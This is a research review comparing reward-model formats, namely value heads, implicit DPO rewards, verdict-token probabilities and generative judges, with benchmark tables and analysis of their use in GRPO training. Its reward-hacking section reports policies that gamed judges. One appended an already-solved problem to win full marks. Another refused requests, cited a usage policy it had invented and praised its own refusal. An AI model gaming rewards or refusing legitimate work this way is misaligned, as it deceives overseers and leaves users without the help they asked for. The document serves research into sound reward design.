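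### Other explanations for the gap

Some researchers instead suggested that implicit reward models might do worse because they are also language models, so they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is harder.

Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write correct ones. To rank correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin of δ, the model never needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when β and δ are both 0.01. A model that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts can therefore rank answers perfectly while writing a correct one at most about 2.7 times in a billion.

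One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks, the implicit reward model distinguished valid from invalid routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the value head's 98.0%. It wrote no valid routes for any training or test network. The routes in training and testing consist of the same few numbers, so the result also fits the theory that implicit rewards are unreliable mainly on unfamiliar tokens.

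Two smaller differences between the formats don't explain the gap either. The implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the response, and it subtracts a reference model's log-probability. With Llama-3.1-8B, a head that averaged all the hidden states still behaved like an ordinary head, and an implicit reward without the reference still behaved like an ordinary one.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes another way implicit rewards can be wrong, even on familiar responses. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the language model has only one adjustable number. Increasing that number raises the first response's implicit reward and lowers the second's by the same amount. If most of the training pairs compare the first response with the third, training raises the first response's reward and gives the lowest reward to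 the second, which is the best response. Large language models are far more flexible than this, so the example proves only that such reversals are possible.

### Why a verdict token is different

P(Yes) is also a token probability, but it behaved much more like the value head than like the implicit reward, because the scored token is "Yes" whatever the response contains. The response's words affect the reward only through the hidden state at the end of the judging prompt, and P(Yes) is close to a linear head on that state. The responses "Yes" and "sure" compete for probability when the reward comes from the probabilities of their own tokens, but not when the model reads each one and then gives a verdict.

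Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to this format. When the model trains on a chosen response, the change in another response's reward is again a weight multiplied by the similarity of their hidden states. That weight is never negative, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gains reward. Similarity to a rejected response usually lowers the reward, but the weight in this case can range from −2 to 1. It can be positive if, for example, the model's most likely next word was "The" instead of a verdict. Training it to write "No" takes probability away from "The", and some of that probability goes to "Yes". Positive weights should become rare once the model reliably answers "Yes" or "No".

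Razin and colleagues didn't test an expected score from 1 to 5, but the same reasoning should apply to it, because the score tokens are also the same for every response.

The results don't favour either P(Yes) or the value head overall. After training on chat, the value head was 3.8 points more accurate on familiar responses, and the two were level on average when the wording or subject changed. After training on mathematics, P(Yes) was 7.0 points less accurate than the value head on RewardBench's mathematics, but 5.8 points more accurate on average when the subject changed.

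This comparison is also less controlled than the one between the value head and the implicit reward, because P(Yes) was trained with a different loss, using cross-entropy to answer "Yes" after every chosen response and "No" after every rejected one. A chosen response may be only the better of two bad ones, so these labels are cruder than the preference itself, which may explain why P(Yes) did worse on chat. The test sets were small, too. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of about 3 points. Accuracy varied by only about 1 point between training runs, but that doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs.

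### Reward margins

Razin and colleagues also measured how far apart the rewards are, which accuracy doesn't show. Their measure, the reward margin, is the average absolute gap between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set. This division makes formats with different scales comparable.

On familiar chat responses, the margin was 1.01 for the value head, 1.08 for P(Yes) and 0.81 for the implicit reward. The value head had a larger margin than the implicit reward in every reported category. Earlier work by the same group proved that when a reward varies little between responses, reinforcement learning has a flatter objective and progresses more slowly.

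P(Yes) kept its wide margins only on familiar subjects. After training on mathematics, its average margin on chat and code was 0.25, compared with 0.76 for the value head and 0.60 for the implicit reward. It ranked those pairs slightly better than the others did, but its rewards varied more from pair to pair than between the two responses in a pair.

### Paraphrased prompts

The wording of the prompt can also change. *RMGAP* pairs four responses in different styles with a prompt that makes one of them the best choice, such as a request for a precise legal definition. It also rewords each prompt in two ways without changing the request. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of the prompt.

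| Model | How it scores | Better of two | Best of four | Same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Value head | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score-token probability | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written score | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written ranking of all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B came within about 3 points of the value head on pairs, even though it had no reward training. With written scores, the same model picked the better response only 43.8% of the time. *RMGAP* counts ties as errors, which probably explains why this figure is below 50%. The value head's greater consistency may come as much from its training on preferences as from its format.

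*RMGAP* also compares a value head and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The value head picked the better response in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO model in 55.4%. This gap of about 7 points is close to the one Razin and colleagues found on reworded chat.

### Values inherited from the base model

A value head relies on pretrained hidden states to generalise, so its scores can also reflect preferences that its annotators never expressed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models had the same developer and preference data, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love",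 and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that this pattern was general. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "ability") or communion (such as "family" and "friendship"). When asked for the best thing, across 54 versions of the question, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The language models showed the same difference in their token probabilities before any reward training.

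Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with the same data and settings to test whether preference data removes the difference between them. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Roughly 100,000 pairs closed most of it, but a gap remained between Qwen and the other two.

Some public reward models have a value head but also keep the language-modelling output, and are trained with an extra loss that preserves their ability to write text. These models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues suggest that preserving the language model may also preserve its biases. If so, generative reward models could inherit more bias than value-head models do, but that would need a controlled test. All of this evidence comes from very short responses, and a preference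 for the word "Freedom" may have little effect on how a model rates a page of advice.

### Benchmark standings

Public benchmarks compare many more models, but with much less control. On *RewardBench* (2024), the best value heads beat the best generative reward models that year. In most of its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to judge, was among the leaders when the benchmark launched, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025).

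A value head was strong again in the comparison published in *Skill-RM* (2026). The table gives a selection of its results, in percent.

| Model | Format | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Value head | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Value head | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Value head | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
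| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Judge with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| RRM-32B | Critique, then verdict | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | Critique, then verdict | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |

The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beat both of the 32-billion-parameter models that write critiques, though it is a quarter of their size. But the scores of the three value-head models differ by up to 17 points. Even the two Skywork models, which have the same size and developer, differ by 6 to 10 points, and the Qwen version scored higher on *RMGAP*. The base model can therefore matter as much as the format.

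The ranking also depends on which models a paper includes. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generative reward model beats all open-source reward models on the average of RewardBench and RM-Bench. The model lists the differences between two responses, turns them into criteria and gives a verdict. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 67.7% for the best value head in the paper's table. That table leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version scores 92.8% in *Skill-RM*, and the proprietary judges it does include date from 2024.

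Scores reported on the same benchmark may come from different tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows its judges all four RewardBench 2 responses at once, while a value head normally rates each one separately. The paper also drops the questions with several correct answers and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing its method.

An overall average can also hide differences between subjects. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most value heads scored only around 70% on mathematical reasoning, and generative models did better. This fits the earlier evidence that critiques help most when there are steps to check.

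Training both formats on the same preference data avoids the biggest problem with leaderboards. *RRC* cites two earlier studies in which generative models trained this way ranked responses much more accurately than value heads, and its own preliminary results are consistent with theirs. But these generative models learn to compare responses directly, while a value head scores each one alone, which may explain the advantage.

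## What does the format change when the score is put to use?

Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between rewards, so the format matters most when the responses are about equally good. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to one prompt and a judge writes "4" for each. Every reward equals the group's mean, and the standard deviation is zero. Training code usually gives such a group advantages of zero, as Su, Yu and colleagues do in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). The policy then learns nothing from the prompt, although the developer has paid for eight responses and eight judgements.

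If one response gets a 5 instead, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Rounding alone can create this gap, because the response with the 5 may have deserved 4.51 and the next best 4.49. Ties also weaken best-of-N. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, at least two of the four responses shared the top score 99% of the time.

A tied score can have no effect on the ranking, even in a mixed reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a quality score from a judge with a measure of whether a plan works when another model executes it. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score, the ranking depends only on the execution measure.

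### Small differences, large advantages

Expected scores rarely tie, but GRPO creates a different problem when it divides by the standard deviation. The table shows two invented groups of eight expected scores.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustered group | 3.72 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| Spread-out group | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
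| Advantage in both | −1.75 | −0.87 | −0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.75 |

The gaps in the second group are 25 times as wide, but the advantages are identical. The first group's scores span only 0.08 points. The judge trained in *REAL* varied by about 0.09 points from one critique to the next, so a judge that varies this much could reverse their order by writing new critiques.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. Division always gives the advantages a variance of 1, and noise makes up this share of it:

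noise variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 within the group and the noise has one of 0.09, noise accounts for 0.0081 / 0.0085, or 95%, of the variance in scores. The policy would mostly learn from chance variation in the judge's critiques. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

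The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The clustered group's advantages then run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the other group's from −1 to 1, so the noise has little effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that this improved both the quality and the variety of a policy's responses. Its reward came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the problem affects value heads as well as expected scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster learning without the division in a small diagnostic run. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, also reports faster learning without it when most rewards in a group are nearly equal.

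Skipping the division can fail when a developer adds up several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With ordinary GRPO, the format was correct 76% of the time. Without the division, that figure averaged 0% over five runs, because the policy improved only on the reward for correct calls.

Binary rewards mostly avoid the noise problem. With eight responses, the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is 0.33 if one response succeeds and 0.50 if four do, so dividing by it changes the strength of the updates by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares this with a reward that averages the votes of up to 40 people. With that reward, one person's vote can produce the same advantage as a unanimous vote, a 40-fold amplification that the paper calls a worst case. One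 run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, which controlled response length, trained normally.

Leaving out the division therefore seems the safer default for a single expected score. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that controls the scale without inflating small differences within a group whose scores are close together.

### Near the top of the scale

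Bounded scores differ less between responses as the policy improves and the scores approach their upper limit. Suppose the judge's log-odds for "Yes" are 1, 2 and 3 for three responses early in training, and 5, 6 and 7 for three responses later on. The gaps in log-odds are the same, but the probability of "Yes" ranges from 0.73 to 0.95 in the early set and only from 0.993 to 0.999 in the later one.

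| | Log-odds | P(Yes) | Range of P(Yes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1, 2, 3 | 0.731, 0.881, 0.953 | 0.222 |
| Late | 5, 6, 7 | 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 | 0.006 |

The gaps in log-odds are the same, but the range of the probabilities has shrunk by a factor of 38. If training uses probabilities and subtracts only the mean, the late group has almost no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the overall size of the advantages but not their spacing. The late group's advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00 with probabilities, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with log-odds. Training on probabilities still pushes down the worst response, but it favours the best over the second-best only about half as strongly.

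*SHIFT* (2026) ran into this problem when it trained a video generator against a model that distinguishes real from generated motion. When it used a sigmoid, the rewards saturated and training effectively stalled. Using the raw logit instead kept the advantages well separated, but *SHIFT* had to clip them to a fixed range because logits are unbounded.

Clipping matters for language models too. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a judge to answer whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity, and calculate the reward from the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their serving software returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so they assign a missing token a log-probability of −50. If seven responses have log-odds of 8 and "No" falls outside the top 20 for an eighth, the eighth's calculated log-odds jump to about 50 and dominate the group, even though its real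 log-odds may have been only slightly above 8.

The same transformation works for an expected score E between 1 and 5, as log((E − 1) / (5 − E)). Scores of 4.80, 4.90 and 4.98 become 2.94, 3.66 and 5.29. This stretches noise near the top of the scale as much as real differences, so it makes sense only if the judge can reliably tell excellent responses apart. A Bradley–Terry value head needs no transformation, since the difference between two of its rewards is already the log-odds that one response beats the other.

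### RRC: rewards from rankings

Another option is to ignore the probabilities and count wins. Wang and colleagues designed *RRC* (August 2026) for generative reward models that write a critique of two responses and name the better one. Each win adds 0.1 to a response's reward, whichever of two ranking methods is used. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair in the group. In anchor-guided ranking, it compares each response with a fixed set of responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote.

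They trained the judges and a value head on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and eight anchors. The probability baseline scores a response by the probability that it beats one reference response. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are chat benchmarks, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

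| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | |
| Value head | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 h |
| Probability, after a critique | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
| Anchor-guided, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

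The rankings beat the probability baseline on all three benchmarks, and by 8 to 12 points on WildBench. The value head and the probability baseline score about the same, and each leads on some benchmarks. The value head was trained only on the preference labels, while the generative models were also trained on the annotators' written reasons, so the generative models' lead over the value head doesn't come from the format alone.

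Wang and colleagues blame saturated probabilities for the weak baseline. When they trained a separate judge to rate single responses after a critique, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. But the ranking methods also use seven or eight opponents, while the baseline uses one. In a test with equal numbers of queries and a 3-billion-parameter judge, averaging the probabilities from repeated queries gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for anchors. This doesn't fully rule out the number of opponents as a cause, because the repeated queries apparently used the same single reference. Averaging the probabilities against the same eight anchors would show whether counting wins is better.

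They also argue that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, but this is false for self-competitive ranking whenever the judge is consistent. Eight responses in a consistent order have 0 through 7 wins, which always gives evenly spaced advantages from −1.53 to 1.53. A group of near-identical responses therefore gets the same advantages as a group that ranges from terrible to excellent, which is the same noise problem as before. Anchors preserve some of the margin, because two similar responses will often beat the same anchors and tie. However, a policy that beats all eight anchors every time gets no further signal.

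*RRC* presents anchors as the version that needs less computation, but with these settings they require 64 comparisons per prompt, while self-competitive ranking requires 28. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as other responses in the group. The shorter training time in the table must therefore have some other cause.

### A verifier's confidence as a soft reward

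Su and colleagues tested a simpler use of probabilities. Their verifier takes the question, the last line of a response and an expert's reference answer, and outputs whether the two answers match. They used either that verdict as a binary reward or the probability of a match, taken from the verdict token, as a soft reward.

They used three reinforcement learning algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and on college exam questions from dozens of subjects. One verifier was Qwen2.5-72B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies in percent.

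| Verifier | Algorithm | Mathematics: binary | Mathematics: soft | Many subjects: binary | Many subjects: soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| 7B | REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| 7B | RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| 72B | REINFORCE | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| 72B | REINFORCE++ | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 72B | RLOO | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |

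The two rewards performed equally well in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because the verifier is almost always certain there, so its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. On the other subjects, the soft reward scored about 2 to 4 points higher with two of the algorithms, but tied or did worse with REINFORCE++. The best soft result was 31.2% and the best binary result was 30.3%, so the soft reward adds less than a point when each is used with its best algorithm. The 72B verifier also graded the final test, which may favour policies trained on its own verdicts.

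A finer score helps only if the extra detail reflects quality. Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward computed without a model, the share of words that a response has in common with the reference. Training on this reward with REINFORCE lowered the policy's accuracy in mathematics from 43.4% to 41.7%. With a crude binary reward that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text, accuracy reached 57.2%.

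### Reward hacking

A policy can also raise its score without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. The risk grows as training moves the policy further from where it started. Researchers measure that distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the policy give to the same text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that true quality grows roughly in proportion to

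√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes the limit set by log M, further training raises only the score. More data lifts that limit slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 11.5 to 13.8, which adds about 10% to the achievable quality.

Value heads have well-documented weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs. In each pair, one response is sound and the other has a single planted flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing caveat or an answer to a slightly different question. In the legal and policy pairs, the two responses have nearly the same length and structure. The table shows how often eight value-head models scored the sound response higher on the 967 test pairs.

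| Model | Parameters | Sound response preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% |

Model size is a poor guide to performance, since a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion. The averages also hide severe failures. When the flaw in a response was that its hedges had been removed, GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the unflawed response only 21% of the time. A policy trained on that model's scores would probably learn to sound certain.

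A linear head can be edited to correct some of the model's errors without retraining. For each type of flaw, Liu, Bo and colleagues take pairs in which the model scores the flawed response above the sound one, and average the difference between the two responses' hidden states. They treat this average as a direction associated with the flaw, then subtract from the head's weights the part that lies along several such directions. Accuracy rose by 15 to 36 points on the types of flaw they targeted, depending on the model, and changed by between −2 and +4 points on the other types. These results are for fixed pairs, and a policy in training could still learn to produce flaws that the edited head rewards.

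Generative rewards fail in other ways. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to check each step of a mathematical solution, then used them to train a policy. Without limits on the format of its answers, the policy learned to add an unrelated problem it had already solved. The reward model judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero. When part of the reward was the fraction of correct steps, the policy split easy work into many trivial steps. Making the reward for each step shrink with the number of steps led it to put the whole solution into a single step. Requiring a single final answer with nothing after it stopped the first exploit. The other two come from the formula that combines the step verdicts, so a value head that scores steps would also be open to them.

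*ScalePRM* also shows that benchmark accuracy can be an unreliable guide to how useful a reward model is in training. The reward model that wrote a rationale for each step was slightly worse at locating errors, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two kinds of error) of 65.7, against 67.5 for the one that gave bare verdicts. But the policy trained with the rationale-writing model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the policy trained with the other averaged 44.1%. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so the gap is uncertain, but there's no sign that the reward model with the higher F1 score produced a better policy.

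### Has anyone compared formats under equal pressure?

To compare the formats fairly, researchers would train the same policy against each one until it had moved the same distance from its starting point, then measure true quality with an independent judge. No published study appears to have compared value heads, expected scores and written scores in this way.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated 0-to-9 ratings from a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth and trained Qwen3 judges of various sizes to reproduce them, some with reasoning and some without. They then used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was always the expected score, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning before scoring.

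After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test set. In reinforcement learning against the judges without reasoning, however, the policy's reward kept rising while its rating from gpt-oss-120b started to fall. Against the judges with reasoning, both rose, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did better than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion.

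However, the policy had earned its high ratings through an exploit. It had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and add a note assessing its own refusal as appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b and also on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning judges therefore didn't prevent reward hacking. They arguably made it worse, because they led the policy to an exploit that also worked on stronger judges, and the usual check would have missed it.

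The comparison is also limited because the reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its ratings, and the reasoning turned out to be essential. Policies trained for the same number of steps may also differ in KL divergence, since one reward may move a policy faster than another.

### What judging costs

A training run with 1,000 steps, 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt requires 1,024,000 ratings. Assume that each prompt has 200 tokens and each response 800, and that one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter judge can process 20,000 input tokens per second or generate 5,000 output tokens per second. Generation is slower because each token can be produced only after the one before it. These speeds are rough assumptions for a modern GPU that handles many requests at once.

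| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value head, or expected score with no critique | 1.0 billion | almost none | 14 |
| One critique of 500 tokens | 1.0 billion | 0.5 billion | 43 |
| Eight critiques of each response | 1.0 billion | 4.1 billion | 242 |
| Every pair compared, with a critique | 6.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 189 |

For comparison, a policy of the same size would need about 46 GPU-hours to write the responses. A value head adds about a third to that, and a single short critique nearly doubles it. Actual experiments are consistent with these estimates. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for their reasoning judges and another 32 for the policy, for about 120 hours. In *RRC*, replacing the value head with a judge that writes critiques lengthened training by only 28%, partly because the judging ran in parallel with the policy updates.

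The difference is much larger when one user is waiting for one rating. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.12 seconds for a one-token verdict from an 8-billion-parameter model and 27 seconds for a verdict after reasoning.

### Serving and hybrids

The formats also need different software support. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, treats a value-head model as a classifier. According to vLLM's *Reward Usages*, a developer sends the text and gets back one result for the whole response, or one per token for models that score every position. Some common architectures work directly, and vLLM tries to convert others. By default, vLLM applies a softmax to the output, so anyone who wants the raw reward should check that setting. A generative reward model runs like any other language model, so a developer can use the same server for judging and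 ordinary requests. Computing an expected score also requires log-probabilities, which are subject to the top-20 limit that affected *RLBFF*.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* aims to get the accuracy of reasoning without running it on every comparison. The model reads two responses and first gives a fast verdict, the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next token. If that verdict seems uncertain, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same model reasons before deciding. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the model doesn't have to process it again.

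Slow reasoning starts only if two measures both show that the model has low confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second depends on how much probability is on other tokens, a quantity that an expected score normally discards.

| Qwen3-8B version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
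| Slow only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

The hybrid matched slow reasoning with 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less waiting time. Waiting time fell by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on the harder JudgeBench, where the model was seldom confident. Overall, the hybrid kept the fast verdict on 39% of the pairs, and about 4% of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning also did harm on 860 of the 14,632 pairs, where the fast verdict was right and the slow one was wrong.

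Although Wu and colleagues describe the fast mode as scalar, it has no value head and can't rate one response alone. To rank eight responses for GRPO, it would have to compare up to 28 pairs, and Wu and colleagues didn't test it in reinforcement learning. Their results also include a strong competitor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a value head on a base model of the same size and averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks without generating any tokens. It was trained on around 20 million annotations, while the hybrid used 20,000 examples, so a developer with little preference data has more reason to spend compute on reasoning.
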